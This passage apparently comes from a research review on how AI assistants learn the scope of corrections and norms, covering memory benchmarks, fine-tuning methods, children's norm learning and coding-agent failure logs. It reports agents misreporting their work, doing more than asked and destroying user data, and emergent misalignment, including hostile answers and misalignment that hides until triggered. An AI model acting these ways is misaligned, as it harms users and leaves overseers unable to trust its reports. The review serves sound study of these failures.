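In the earlier example of the coffee lover who can afford only the self-serve urn, Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from a list of four replies. But when it wrote its own answer, it began "Skip the urn" and advised the user to get coffee at another shop later. Lu and colleagues suggest that the list may help because it shows that setting the preference aside is an option. An office assistant usually has to draft an email without such a list.

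The comparison between the two versions is rough. Another model graded the written answers and counted even implicit reliance on a preference as use, and the researchers excluded answers that offered two options without committing to either. Still, the gap is so large that grading details are unlikely to explain all of it.

Filtering memories by topic doesn't solve the problem. Lu and colleagues tested a filter that checked whether the preference was relevant to the request, and it let the preference through in both situations in 98.6% of pairs. A preference about coffee is relevant to any request about coffee, even when the user can't afford to follow it. Similarly, such a filter would let through a note about formal greetings for every email that has a greeting.

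In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) included a test of scope among five tasks on the misuse of memory. In one example, a user's preference for concise writing shouldn't make an assistant leave required details out of a team report. They tested seven memory systems with two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and compared the results with those from giving the model the full conversation.

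| Scope task | Correct answers, Qwen3-8B | Followed the memory out of scope, Qwen3-8B | Correct answers, DeepSeek | Followed the memory out of scope, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 70.0% | 24.7% | 79.0% | 17.0% |
| A-Mem | 53.1% | 35.0% | 83.0% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 13.3% | 27.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% |
| SuperMemory | 34.7% | 57.0% | 74.3% | 19.0% |

With six of the seven memory systems, Qwen3-8B followed memories out of scope more often than when it had the full conversation. With DeepSeek, the effects were small, and A-Mem did slightly better than the full conversation. Mem0 cut DeepSeek's correct answers from 79% to 28%, but out-of-scope use rose by only four points. Most of the extra mistakes must therefore have been of some other kind, perhaps because Mem0 had dropped details that the model needed.

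Across the benchmark as a whole, too, most errors came after retrieval. With Mem0, A-Mem and another system, LightMem, 61% to 62% of Qwen3-8B's errors occurred after the system had found the relevant memory. Corrections that replace earlier ones caused particular trouble. A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new version of a preference in nearly every case, but Qwen3-8B then answered correctly only 24% of the time.

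### Does reducing one error increase the other?

Suppose the office's norm covers the 20 weekly messages to clients and not the 80 to colleagues, but the assistant's note says only to use formal greetings. If the assistant can't tell when the note applies and follows it at random half the time, about 10 clients will get a greeting that is too casual and 40 colleagues one that is too stiff. If its developers make it more cautious, so that it follows the note a quarter of the time, about 15 clients and 20 colleagues will get the wrong greeting. The assistant then makes fewer mistakes overall but more with clients. An assistant that knew the note was about clients could avoid both kinds of mistake.

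General warnings seem to work mostly by making models more cautious. Lu and colleagues tried a stricter prompt, telling models that a preference can be true without being applicable. With this prompt, Opus 5 used preferences out of place in 3.6% of cases when choosing replies, down from 11.5%. But seven of the eight models also used preferences less often where they belonged. The prompt could still help overall, as GPT-6 Astra's success rate on written answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%.

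Xiang and colleagues found a starker trade-off with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Telling it to use memory only when appropriate improved its accuracy by 31.6 points when a memory in the full conversation conflicted with the evidence, but made it 13 to 21 points worse at tasks that called for personalisation. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy in every setting they tried, apparently because the model produced justifications for answers that the memory had shaped.

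A system can reduce both errors if it has better information about where each correction applies. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that turns corrections into short rules and links each rule to a trigger, the point in the work where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. At the start, the agent sees the rules that always apply. It sees the others only when it reaches a matching step, which also makes it less likely to forget them during a long task.

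Tests of the system used Claude Opus 4.7 and covered 71 scenarios. Each scenario contained corrections about one subject and then tested the agent on another. Overall compliance was 10% without memory, 55% with a simple search over past sessions and 95% with the new system. The scores were 50%, 65% and 96% in the eight scenarios about keeping rules within scope, and 67%, 67% and 100% in the three about generalisation.

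Less developed versions of the system showed a trade-off between following corrections and applying them too broadly. One scenario tested whether the agent would wrongly apply a correction to a case it didn't cover. The agent scored 100% without memory, 40% with simple search, and 0% with each of three more elaborate versions, although those three followed corrections better overall. Of the versions with memory, only the final one scored 100%.

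This is encouraging but limited evidence that models can follow corrections better without over-applying them more. The improvement in generalisation over simple search comes from a single scenario, and the same team built the system, the benchmark and the grading criteria. A side result also gives some reason to doubt that reasons will help models judge a rule's scope. Adding a one-sentence justification to each rule left compliance flat or slightly lower, because the agent sometimes overrode the rule after weighing the reason.

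Both errors can also increase together as a memory grows. When Zhou and colleagues expanded TellOnce's library from 47 rules to 497, the share of applicable rules that it selected for a task fell from 93.3% to 80.0%, and the share of selected rules that applied fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. An assistant that chooses rules well at first may therefore need a better way of choosing them as it stores more.

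### From one user's preferences to an office's norms

In most of these experiments, a model plays the person giving the corrections. Zhou and colleagues tested how realistic this is by comparing their simulated users with five AI researchers at 790 points in the researchers' own sessions. The simulated user objected at 95% of the points where the real person had objected and stayed silent at 94% of the others. But it raised the same underlying preference only 67% of the time. This matters because the reason for a correction often determines how broadly it applies.

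*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead collects real users' judgments of when a memory should shape a reply. That is better evidence of what people want, but it still concerns what each person wants for themselves. A norm differs in ways that matter to the design of a memory:

- **Who can set it aside.** TellOnce gives the user's current instructions priority over stored rules, which makes sense for that user's own preferences. If the office requires formal greetings to clients, a new sales hire can't waive the norm by asking for "Hi".
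- **What happens when people disagree.** If two analysts have asked for different revenue measures, Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system gives each analyst the one they prefer. An assistant that did this with greetings would let the office's norm depend on who happened to be asking.
- **Where it holds.** Participants in the workplace study *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) worried that an agent with shared memory would take what it learned in a space with 20 people into one with 1,500.

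Memory experiments with individual users therefore show fairly well whether a model acts on a stored rule and how easily it applies one too widely. They show little about whether it can tell that a correction reflects what the whole office wants. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes letting people decide whether a correction should become a general rule. An agent that detects someone repeatedly changing its work in the same way can draft such a rule, which takes effect only if the team approves it.

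Some studies of organisational rules use hypothetical companies. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026), for example, uses 11 purchasing rules that the researchers wrote and placed in the company's documents. Software projects offer a more realistic setting, because their norms and code are often public. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites earlier work by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that changes proposed by coding agents need substantial revision to meet a project's conventions.

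*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 160 norms from six open-source projects. Contributors to one of these projects, Jinja, a tool for generating text from templates, are asked to record each change in a changelog. An agent using Qwen 3.5 Flash added a feature to Jinja that passed all 171 tests of whether the code worked, but it didn't update the changelog, which wasn't mentioned in the task.

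The researchers' system, RepoNorm, reads a project's documents, code and history before any task begins and writes down the norms it finds, with their conditions and exceptions. It also searches for counterexamples, which the newcomers in *NormGym* made little use of. In Jinja, its initial rule was that every function that reduces a list to one value returns "undefined" when the list is empty. The functions that return the first, last, smallest and largest items fitted this rule. But the function that adds up a list normally returns zero, and the one that joins text returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrowed the rule to functions that pick an item from the list.

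He and colleagues then gave agents 121 coding tasks, with and without RepoNorm's notes. Contribution norms cover work that accompanies the code, such as tests, documentation and changelog entries.

| Model | Contribution norms followed, without and with notes | Norms the task left unstated, without and with notes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% → 49.2% | 52.1% → 61.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% → 43.4% | 50.1% → 55.8% |
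| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% → 33.3% | 43.4% → 49.7% |

General documentation about the projects made little difference to compliance, so the agents seem to have benefited from having the norms spelled out. They still broke more than half of the contribution norms. Compliance was also low in the coding test by Zhou and colleagues, where the best model produced working code that met every applicable norm in only 10 of the 121 tasks.

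These norms come from real projects, so the study is more relevant to an office than any of the studies with simulated users. But the scores count only norms that apply to a task, so an agent could have followed others needlessly without losing points. In a sample of the norms that RepoNorm accepted, 86% were correct, so some such mistakes were possible. RepoNorm also learns from documents and code, while the office assistant has only a few struck-out words to learn from.

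*Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to learning from corrections. An agent tries to solve a project's past problems without seeing the answers, compares each attempt with the change the project accepted, and saves the lessons for later work. The researchers test it on changes the project accepted later than the ones it learned from. Each accepted change is much like a supervisor's unexplained rewrite of an email, since the agent sees what someone else did instead and has to work out which differences reflect a norm and which are just one programmer's habits.

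## Experiments on corrections that change a model's weights

A saved lesson affects a model only when a system puts it back into the context. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a correction can affect every later reply without being retrieved. That might help with agents that didn't follow a rule even when it was in their context. But the same weights produce emails to both clients and colleagues, and they contain no entry limiting a rule to one group.

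### Why training doesn't know where to stop

Suppose developers fine-tune the office assistant on a few corrected client emails. For each one, the training procedure calculates a loss, a number that measures how improbable the model finds the corrected version:

loss = −log P(corrected reply | request)

It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. Making the model formal only with Sam lowers the loss, but so does making it formal with everyone. The data contain no messages to colleagues, so becoming formal with them doesn't raise the loss.

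The loss also leaves out the evidence that the size principle relies on. It depends on how probable the model makes each reply given the request, not on how the requests were selected. Four corrections to client messages therefore contribute the same loss whether the supervisor read all the mail or only client mail, although they are evidence against the broad rule only if the supervisor read all of it. Developers could supply the missing evidence by adding messages to colleagues that the supervisor read and did not correct.

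### Turning one sentence of feedback into training data

Stephan and colleagues built a method, C3PO, that adds evidence of this kind. It starts with one sentence of feedback and generates its own training data:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of request where the feedback might apply and writes in-scope requests for each.
2. GPT-4 also writes near-scope requests, which look related but should get the usual answer. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset.
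3. The model answers all the requests as it normally would. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to prefer the revised answers in scope and to keep giving its original answers everywhere else.

The last step combines two kinds of loss:

total loss = preference loss (in-scope) + λ₁ × copying loss (unrelated) + λ₂ × copying loss (near-scope)

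preference loss = −log σ( log [P(revised) ÷ P₀(revised)] − log [P(original) ÷ P₀(original)] )

P is a probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the same probability before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The preference loss falls as the revised answer gains probability relative to the original. The copying losses fall as the model gets better at reproducing its old answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily these losses count.

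Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on a small model, Mistral-7B, with 100 pieces of feedback. The in-scope score measures how much better the model followed the feedback on requests where it applied, and the best possible score is 1. The out-of-scope score measures how much the model's behaviour changed on other requests, both near-scope and unrelated, and 0 means no change.

| Method | Improvement in scope | Change out of scope |
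|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers and on original answers out of scope | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Preference loss only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Feedback in the prompt spread almost as far as it did with the preference loss alone, even though the prompt told the model to apply it only where relevant, so overgeneralisation is not limited to fine-tuning. The methods in the last two rows used the same preference pairs, but adding the original answers for out-of-scope examples cut the unwanted change by about 70% and also improved the model's behaviour in scope.

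C3PO trains a model to apply a correction only within a certain scope, but GPT-4 chooses that scope by reading the feedback, and the test requests come from the same generated categories. If the supervisor strikes out "Hi Sam!" without comment, GPT-4 has to guess the scope. If it guesses that the rule covers everyone, C3PO would train the assistant to be stiff with colleagues, and the test would count this as a success.

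When Stephan and colleagues made the model match all its original word probabilities where the feedback didn't apply, rather than just reproduce its original answers, it followed the feedback much less well where it did apply. They also trained a small set of extra weights for each piece of feedback. For ten pairs of feedback, they added the two sets together, and the model followed both pieces almost as well as it had followed each alone. An office could perhaps undo one bad correction by removing its set of weights, without retraining the model, although it would have many more corrections than the two combined here.

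C3PO discards the feedback after using it to write training data. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes later methods that keep each criticism in the training example, next to the revised answer it led to. The model can then learn how criticisms relate to revisions, which might help it interpret later criticisms.

### A narrow fault that changed general conduct

In C3PO's tests, the researchers checked whether the requested change also appeared where it shouldn't, such as emojis missing from messages to friends. Fine-tuning can also change completely different kinds of behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe such an effect, which they first reported in 2025 and named emergent misalignment.

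Betley et al. fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant gave the user code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, the rate was about 50%.

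The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Nor did secure code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the spread depends on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. Code that sabotages an unsuspecting user is consistent with a narrow rule about programming, but also with the assistant being malicious.

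The 20% figure probably overstates how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it comes from eight questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they chose in advance, the rate was 6%.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that a company might well choose: 50 questions and answers about hiring, performance reviews and conflict at work. The answers were professional in tone but tended to explain individual problems in structural terms. After training, the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice moved to the political left. The average shift was about 90% as large as after training on 200 openly left-leaning answers about economics. Training on right-leaning business advice moved its answers to the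 right.

Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed after the economics training, so the model had learned something more specific than a new tone. Another model scored most of these answers, but the pattern also appeared in multiple-choice tests that didn't need a model to score them. Answers to an existing survey of political opinions shifted in the expected directions, but only slightly.

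This is a risk for any office that wants to train an assistant on approved emails. Fifty emails would contain the right greetings, but they would also reflect the opinions and habits of whoever wrote them. Fine-tuning does not separate the features the supervisor cared about from the rest.

### What widens or limits the spread

One influence is the context in which the model learns. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models to pick up behaviours such as mentioning goblins or agreeing with users' wrong answers. They trained each model under just one of 15 standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and then measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under that instruction than under others.

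Behaviours learned under the "helpful assistant" instruction spread widely, while those learned under more unusual instructions tended not to. The further an instruction moved the model's internal state from its default before training, the more narrowly the behaviour spread (the average correlation was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other). Zhao and colleagues suggest that a default persona influences the model in every context, so training that changes this persona affects its behaviour in all of them. Training under a distinctive instruction can have a more local effect.

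They also tested this by first training a model to respond to a "playful" instruction much as it would with no instruction. When the model then learned to agree with wrong answers under the playful instruction, the gap between the playful context and the others was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step.

A distinctive cue can limit how far a learned behavior spreads, even when the training data contain no examples of different behavior. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models learned only from harmful advice, and each request ended with an instruction to answer between two special markers. The models then gave misaligned answers to other questions 12% to 23% of the time with that instruction and at most 1% of the time without it.

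This gives developers some control over scope, but the cue may not match the situations where the norm applies. Suppose every client email in the training data has a case number. The assistant could learn to be formal only when there is a case number, and then write "Hi" to a new client who doesn't have one.

Developers can also make a model less likely to learn an unwanted behaviour by requesting it during training, as with the request for insecure code. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model would normally learn both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had already made Spanish likely, so training didn't need to change the weights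 as much to produce it. This method requires developers to know in advance which behaviour they don't want the model to learn.

Such remedies can also hide the spread without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined inoculation, mixing in harmless data, and further training on good behaviour. After any of the three, a model could look well behaved on standard questions, but the misalignment returned when the prompt resembled the original training data. A developer who checked the office assistant only on generic messages could miss a similar problem.

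Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early is enough to prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment of this kind in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. It usually appeared after a model had learned most of the task. By stopping training before it appeared, they could keep an average of 93% of the coding skill.

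Betley and colleagues had concluded from a model with 32 billion weights that early stopping probably wouldn't work, because the model kept improving at the task after its general behavior began to worsen. The two findings come from different models and tests. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a model as safe if it didn't differ significantly from one trained on secure code, so they may have missed small changes.

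Other results suggest that there is often a trade-off between learning a behaviour and limiting its spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the better a model fitted its harmful training data, the more misaligned it usually became elsewhere. Changing the training schedule didn't help. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also reports that methods for reducing the spread generally reduced learning of the intended behaviour. One exception was changing only the model's later layers, which limited the spread of unsafe advice once the model had learned it well.

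The most promising remedy resembles C3PO's use of original answers. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mixed ordinary assistant data, equal to 5% of the training set, into four harmful datasets. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than a normal model did. This cut emergent misalignment by an average of 94% in a 7-billion-weight model, which still learned the narrow behaviour as well as it did without the added data.

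They also tried penalising the model for departing from its original probabilities on the training examples. This reduced the spread too, but it could stop the model from learning anything unusual. In a test of algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, the model got 30% to 38% of the answers right after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% with the penalty. A local norm may likewise require the opposite of what the model would normally do.

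Even the selected data might not help with greetings. Kaczér et al. could choose useful examples because they knew they wanted to prevent malice, but a developer who doesn't know whether a rule covers colleagues can't choose examples that show whom it covers.

The spread is also difficult to predict. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that the best predictor of one model's side effects was how other models had changed after the same training. In one model, many side effects of fine-tuning didn't depend on which trait the researchers were trying to teach. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that rival explanations of why the effects of narrow training spread so far are based on different models and datasets, so nobody has been able to test them against each other.

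### Learning the same material in context and in the weights

Fine-tuning can also generalise too little. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts in one condition and put the same facts in its context in the other. The facts used made-up words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", so that the model couldn't already know them. They then tested the model on what followed from the facts, such as whether glon are less dangerous than femp.

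The model usually did better with the facts in context than after fine-tuning on them. The difference was largest in a test on fictional celebrities. The model learned from text that gave each name before its description, then had to give the name that matched a description. It was almost always right with the text in context and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The model also did better in context when it had to combine two statements. The same was true in a preliminary test with an invented procedure for transforming formulas, especially when there were few examples. The procedure is probably closer to a norm than the facts are.

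The gap was smaller when the facts formed a rich system of categories, perhaps because other facts in the system supported the same conclusions. Neither method did well when the training data contained only one fact about a category. Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having the model draw conclusions from the facts in context and adding those conclusions to the training data. In many tests, this worked better than in-context learning. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) examines a different approach, in which the fine-tuned model reasons before it answers.

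Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, and other comparisons are less favourable to in-context learning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, noted that earlier studies had compared models of different sizes. When they used the same models and number of examples for both methods, fine-tuned models could generalise well to new kinds of data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how well models learned the grammar of artificial languages. Fine-tuning worked better on new strings from the same language, while the results of in-context learning varied a lot between models.

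Graham and colleagues compared how prompting and fine-tuning change a model's opinions. Putting five of the economics answers in the prompt shifted GPT-4.1's answers about economics almost as much as fine-tuning did, but had much less effect on other subjects. The fine-tuned model had trained on 200 answers, four times each, so some of its larger shift on other subjects may come from the number of examples.

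These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the effects of fine-tuning spread too little, tested whether a model could draw conclusions from what it had learned. Graham and colleagues, who found that they spread too far, tested whether a model's general outlook changed. The same assistant could fail in both ways. After training on the statements "Ms Ortiz is a client" and "clients get formal greetings", it might not combine them and might still greet her with "Hi Ana". After training on formal emails, it might become formal with everyone. More training could make the second problem worse without fixing the first.

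### Do children overgeneralise for the same reason?

A fine-tuned assistant that becomes formal with everyone overgeneralizes in much the same way as a child who sees four Glerks break a rule about ribbons and then applies the rule to everyone on the island. The assistant and the child may make this mistake for different reasons.

The best evidence for a common mechanism is the experiment in which users asked for insecure code. The same code changed the model's general conduct only when the assistant seemed to be deceiving someone. Three-year-olds inferred a norm from a stranger's deliberate action but not from an accident. In both cases, how far the learner generalised depended on the apparent intention behind the behaviour. But the user's request may have worked simply as a cue, like the special markers, without the model inferring anything about intentions.

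Other evidence suggests that the mechanisms differ between children and models. Children who overgeneralise usually apply one rule to too many people or situations, whereas emergent misalignment changes many kinds of behaviour at once, and some side effects of fine-tuning have little to do with the lesson. The children also saw only a single action, while the models in these experiments were trained on between 50 and several thousand examples.

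To look for an explanation, Zhang and colleagues examined their models' internal responses to the training requests and to unrelated test questions. Fine-tuning had moved both in similar directions, and the shifts tended to be more similar when the responses had overlapped more before training. What a model learns from some inputs may therefore spread to others that it already represents in a similar way. Children might also generalise by similarity, but generalising this way doesn't require a learner to consider what a norm is or who enforces it.

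Children and models may differ most clearly in how they treat the choice of examples. Xu and Tenenbaum's preschoolers took account of who had chosen the examples of a new word, but the ordinary training loss contains no term for that. A model might still have learned to do so from its earlier training, and researchers could test this with the office emails. They could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same client corrections, telling one copy in each training request that the supervisor reads all the mail and the other that the supervisor reads only client mail. If the first copy stayed more relaxed with colleagues than the second, its overgeneralisation would depend on the evidence as children's does. If both became equally stiff, the model would probably resemble children only in the outcome.

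## Corrections observed at home and at work

In an experiment, researchers decide how many corrections a learner gets and how much each one reveals, but parents and supervisors don't plan their corrections this way. Researchers can check how much evidence learners get in ordinary life from observers' records of mothers correcting toddlers at home and software logs of developers correcting coding agents.

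Much of the research on children assumes that they get very little evidence about norms. Partington and colleagues, for example, argue that a theory of norm learning has to explain how people infer whom a rule covers from one or a few cases, without anyone telling them whom it doesn't cover.

### How often mothers correct toddlers

For *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, Dahl (2016) studied 26 families in the western United States. An observer filmed each child at home for two and a half hours at 14 months, and most of the children again at 19 and 24 months. The observer logged each time the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or criticised what the child had done. The main analysis included 1,861 such corrections over 72 visits, or about one every six minutes.

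| What the mother objected to | Share of corrections | Corrections per hour | How often she compromised or gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess or inconvenience, such as spilling food | 56.0% | 5.8 | 10.3% |
| Danger to the child, such as climbing on furniture | 37.6% | 3.9 | 7.0% |
| Harm to others, such as hitting or biting | 6.4% | 0.7 | 2.5% |

Other studies suggest similar or higher rates. Dahl's dissertation based on the same visits, *Mothers' Orientations to Infants' Moral, Prudential, and Pragmatic Transgressions* (2014), cites earlier observations of 10 to 20 conflicts an hour between one-year-olds and their caregivers. For *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, Bailey watched 15 mothers at home. They gave a command about every two minutes, although not every command is a correction.

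Dahl's rate is probably higher than the whole-day average, because every visit included a mealtime, when conflicts are especially frequent, and an older sibling was always present. But even at half the observed rate, a toddler awake for ten hours would receive about 50 corrections a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

### What a correction tells a toddler

Mothers explained 41% of these corrections, and only 11% to 17% of those explanations described the act as wrong in general, as in "We don't run in the stairs". Toddlers therefore heard a general rule in roughly 5% of corrections, or about once every two hours.

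Other explanations contained clues about a rule's scope. "That'll hurt your sister" applies to kicking as well as hitting. "Don't get your toys out now because we're going to Grandpa's house" limits the ban to that afternoon.

In about 90% of cases, the mother also stepped in before the child had completed the forbidden act, so there was little doubt about which action she meant. But the observers typically had to phone the mother about 30% to 40% of the situations they had filmed, because they weren't sure why she had intervened.

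Children may be able to tell what kind of norm is at stake from their mother's tone and use of force. In a 2013 study, Dahl and Campos interviewed 60 mothers, who were more likely to report using physical force when a child had harmed someone than when the child had made a mess, and less likely to report distracting the child. Dahl notes a similar pattern in recordings of mothers' voices. Mothers were most likely to sound stern in response to harm to others and fearful in response to danger, while inconvenience was associated with a loving or playful tone. By about three, children tend to judge that moral norms apply more generally than conventions. These differences in mothers' reactions could help children learn that, but the interviews and recordings can't show whether they do.

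A mother's silence is much harder to interpret. Dahl's observers also logged 172 occasions when a child used force on someone, and the mother responded to only 94 of them. Some were accidents, and sometimes the mother was in another room. In another study that Dahl cites, mothers responded to 85% of moral transgressions, 62% of dangerous ones and 46% of merely inconvenient ones. So a toddler who empties a drawer and isn't corrected can't safely conclude that emptying drawers is allowed.

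### Many corrections, but few for some rules

Toddlers in these families get many corrections overall, including many about a few important rules. At the observed rate, a child would hear an objection to hurting people several times a day. One mother in the interviews by Dahl and Campos said of her 21-month-old, "I've told him no biting before over and over again."

Corrections about conventions were much rarer. They made up only about 2% of the situations that Dahl's observers recorded, and the main analysis left them out. Two percent is roughly 40 corrections in 180 hours of observation, or one every four to five hours for all conventions combined. If a family enforced ten conventions equally, each would come up about once in 45 hours. A norm about greetings would count as a convention.

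The rate of correction probably changes with age. Smetana, Kochanska and Chuang (2000) studied mothers' rules for children at 14 and 24 months. The rules were mostly about safety, property and how to treat other people, and rules about conventions appeared as the children got older.

Children have little evidence about many individual norms, but they receive many corrections overall. This matters for interpreting the experiments in which three-year-olds infer a norm from a single action. By that age, a child like those in Dahl's study may have received tens of thousands of corrections, which could have taught them what rules tend to be like. This experience with other norms makes the children more like a language model that has already read about many offices than the single example suggests.

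Older children also get evidence by talking. Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008), in *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, searched transcripts of family talk for words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean". They found 1,333 moral conversations involving two children aged two and a half to five. The children usually took an active part, and one of their main purposes was to give or ask for reasons. A child who doesn't understand a correction can ask "why?", and the answer may reveal more about its scope than several more corrections would.

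Partington and colleagues cite this study to support their claim that parents rarely teach moral rules explicitly. Two children are a small basis for that claim, and a search for evaluative words could miss a bare "no!" or a rule stated without such words. Dahl's finding that few corrections included a general rule supports the claim, at least for toddlers.

These figures may not be universal. The families in Dahl's study lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and 77% of the caregivers had a college degree. BaYaka adults seldom single out an offender and may correct their children far less often, yet those children still learn to share.

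### What went wrong in 20,574 coding sessions

The largest body of evidence on corrections to AI systems at work comes from programming. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Most came from developers who had published their chat histories with a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from an early release of the dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues describe in *SWE-chat* (2026).

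Tang and colleagues looked for "misalignment", which they defined as any divergence between the agent and the developer that made the developer object. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it rejected almost half of them, often because the developer had not complained or because the log didn't show what the agent had done. This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

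GPT-5.4 then sorted the episodes by what had gone wrong. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an episode could have several labels.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Built infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
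| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Declared a feature complete just before it failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current files |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed a slide when asked why it looked as it did |
| Used a malformed command | 2.87% | Used a command separator that the system didn't support |

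Breaking an explicit constraint means failing to follow a stated rule, while misreading the developer's intent is closer to failing to infer an unstated one.

Tang and colleagues attributed about 74% of the broken constraints to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. This fits the TellOnce tests, in which agents often ignored rules that were in view. However, this was also the default label when no more specific cause fitted, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts on causes only 72% of the time.

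The two problems also overlap. In one episode listed as a broken constraint, an agent helping to set up passwordless login made changes that destroyed existing user data. Its later changes would have deleted the pool of user accounts again. Tang and colleagues say the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible, so this was at least partly a failure of inference.

An agent can also misread intent without failing to infer a norm. In 44% of these episodes, the developer had left an important gap in the request, as when one asked, "could we paginate?" That developer wanted page buttons, which is a preference about one website, and nobody had corrected the agent about it before. The 26.95% figure therefore shows that agents often fill gaps wrongly, but it doesn't measure how often they fail to learn from corrections.

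These percentages are also shares of failures, not failure rates. The study didn't count the constraints that agents followed. If developers state constraints constantly and agents obey nearly all of them, broken constraints could still be the most common complaint.

### What happened after the correction

Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) had a resolution visible in the conversation. The outcome of the rest is unknown. The agent didn't necessarily fail in those episodes, since developers are more likely to report that something is still broken than to confirm that it works.

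Among the visible resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back, 5.52% came when the developer took over, and 2.99% came from the agent correcting itself. The method partly guarantees that agents will look this dependent on correction, because an episode entered the dataset only if the developer had objected. Mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed first would usually be missing.

A controlled test gives a better idea of how well explicit corrections work. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 recent models 61 programming tasks whose requirements arrived in stages. A program reported failures to the agent, up to twice per stage. The models completed 64.1% of the tasks with these reports and 51.6% without them. But when an agent failed a stage at first, it met every requirement so far within two corrections only 15.4%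 of the time. Later work also broke 11.4% of the requirements the agents had already met.

These requirements were about what the software should do, so they weren't norms. The results still show that an agent can fix the fault a user points out and leave something else wrong. Of the individual repairs that succeeded, 20.9% left another stated requirement unmet.

Tang and colleagues also found misalignment in 51.9% of sessions that directly followed a session with misalignment in the same project, compared with 33.6% of those that followed a session without any. Each of the seven kinds of problem was also followed by another of the same kind more often than chance would predict.

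The study didn't track individual rules, so this result doesn't show that agents forget corrections. An agent that ignores a request on Monday to keep the code short and a ban on a certain library on Tuesday has broken two constraints without repeating a mistake. The result could also arise because some projects are harder or some developers complain more. To measure forgetting, researchers would have to identify the rule behind each correction, find the later occasions when it applied, and count how often the agent broke it again.

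The overall rate of misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases. One explanation, Tang and colleagues suggest, is that training rewards working code, which a computer can test, more than following a developer's constraints.

### How often users push back

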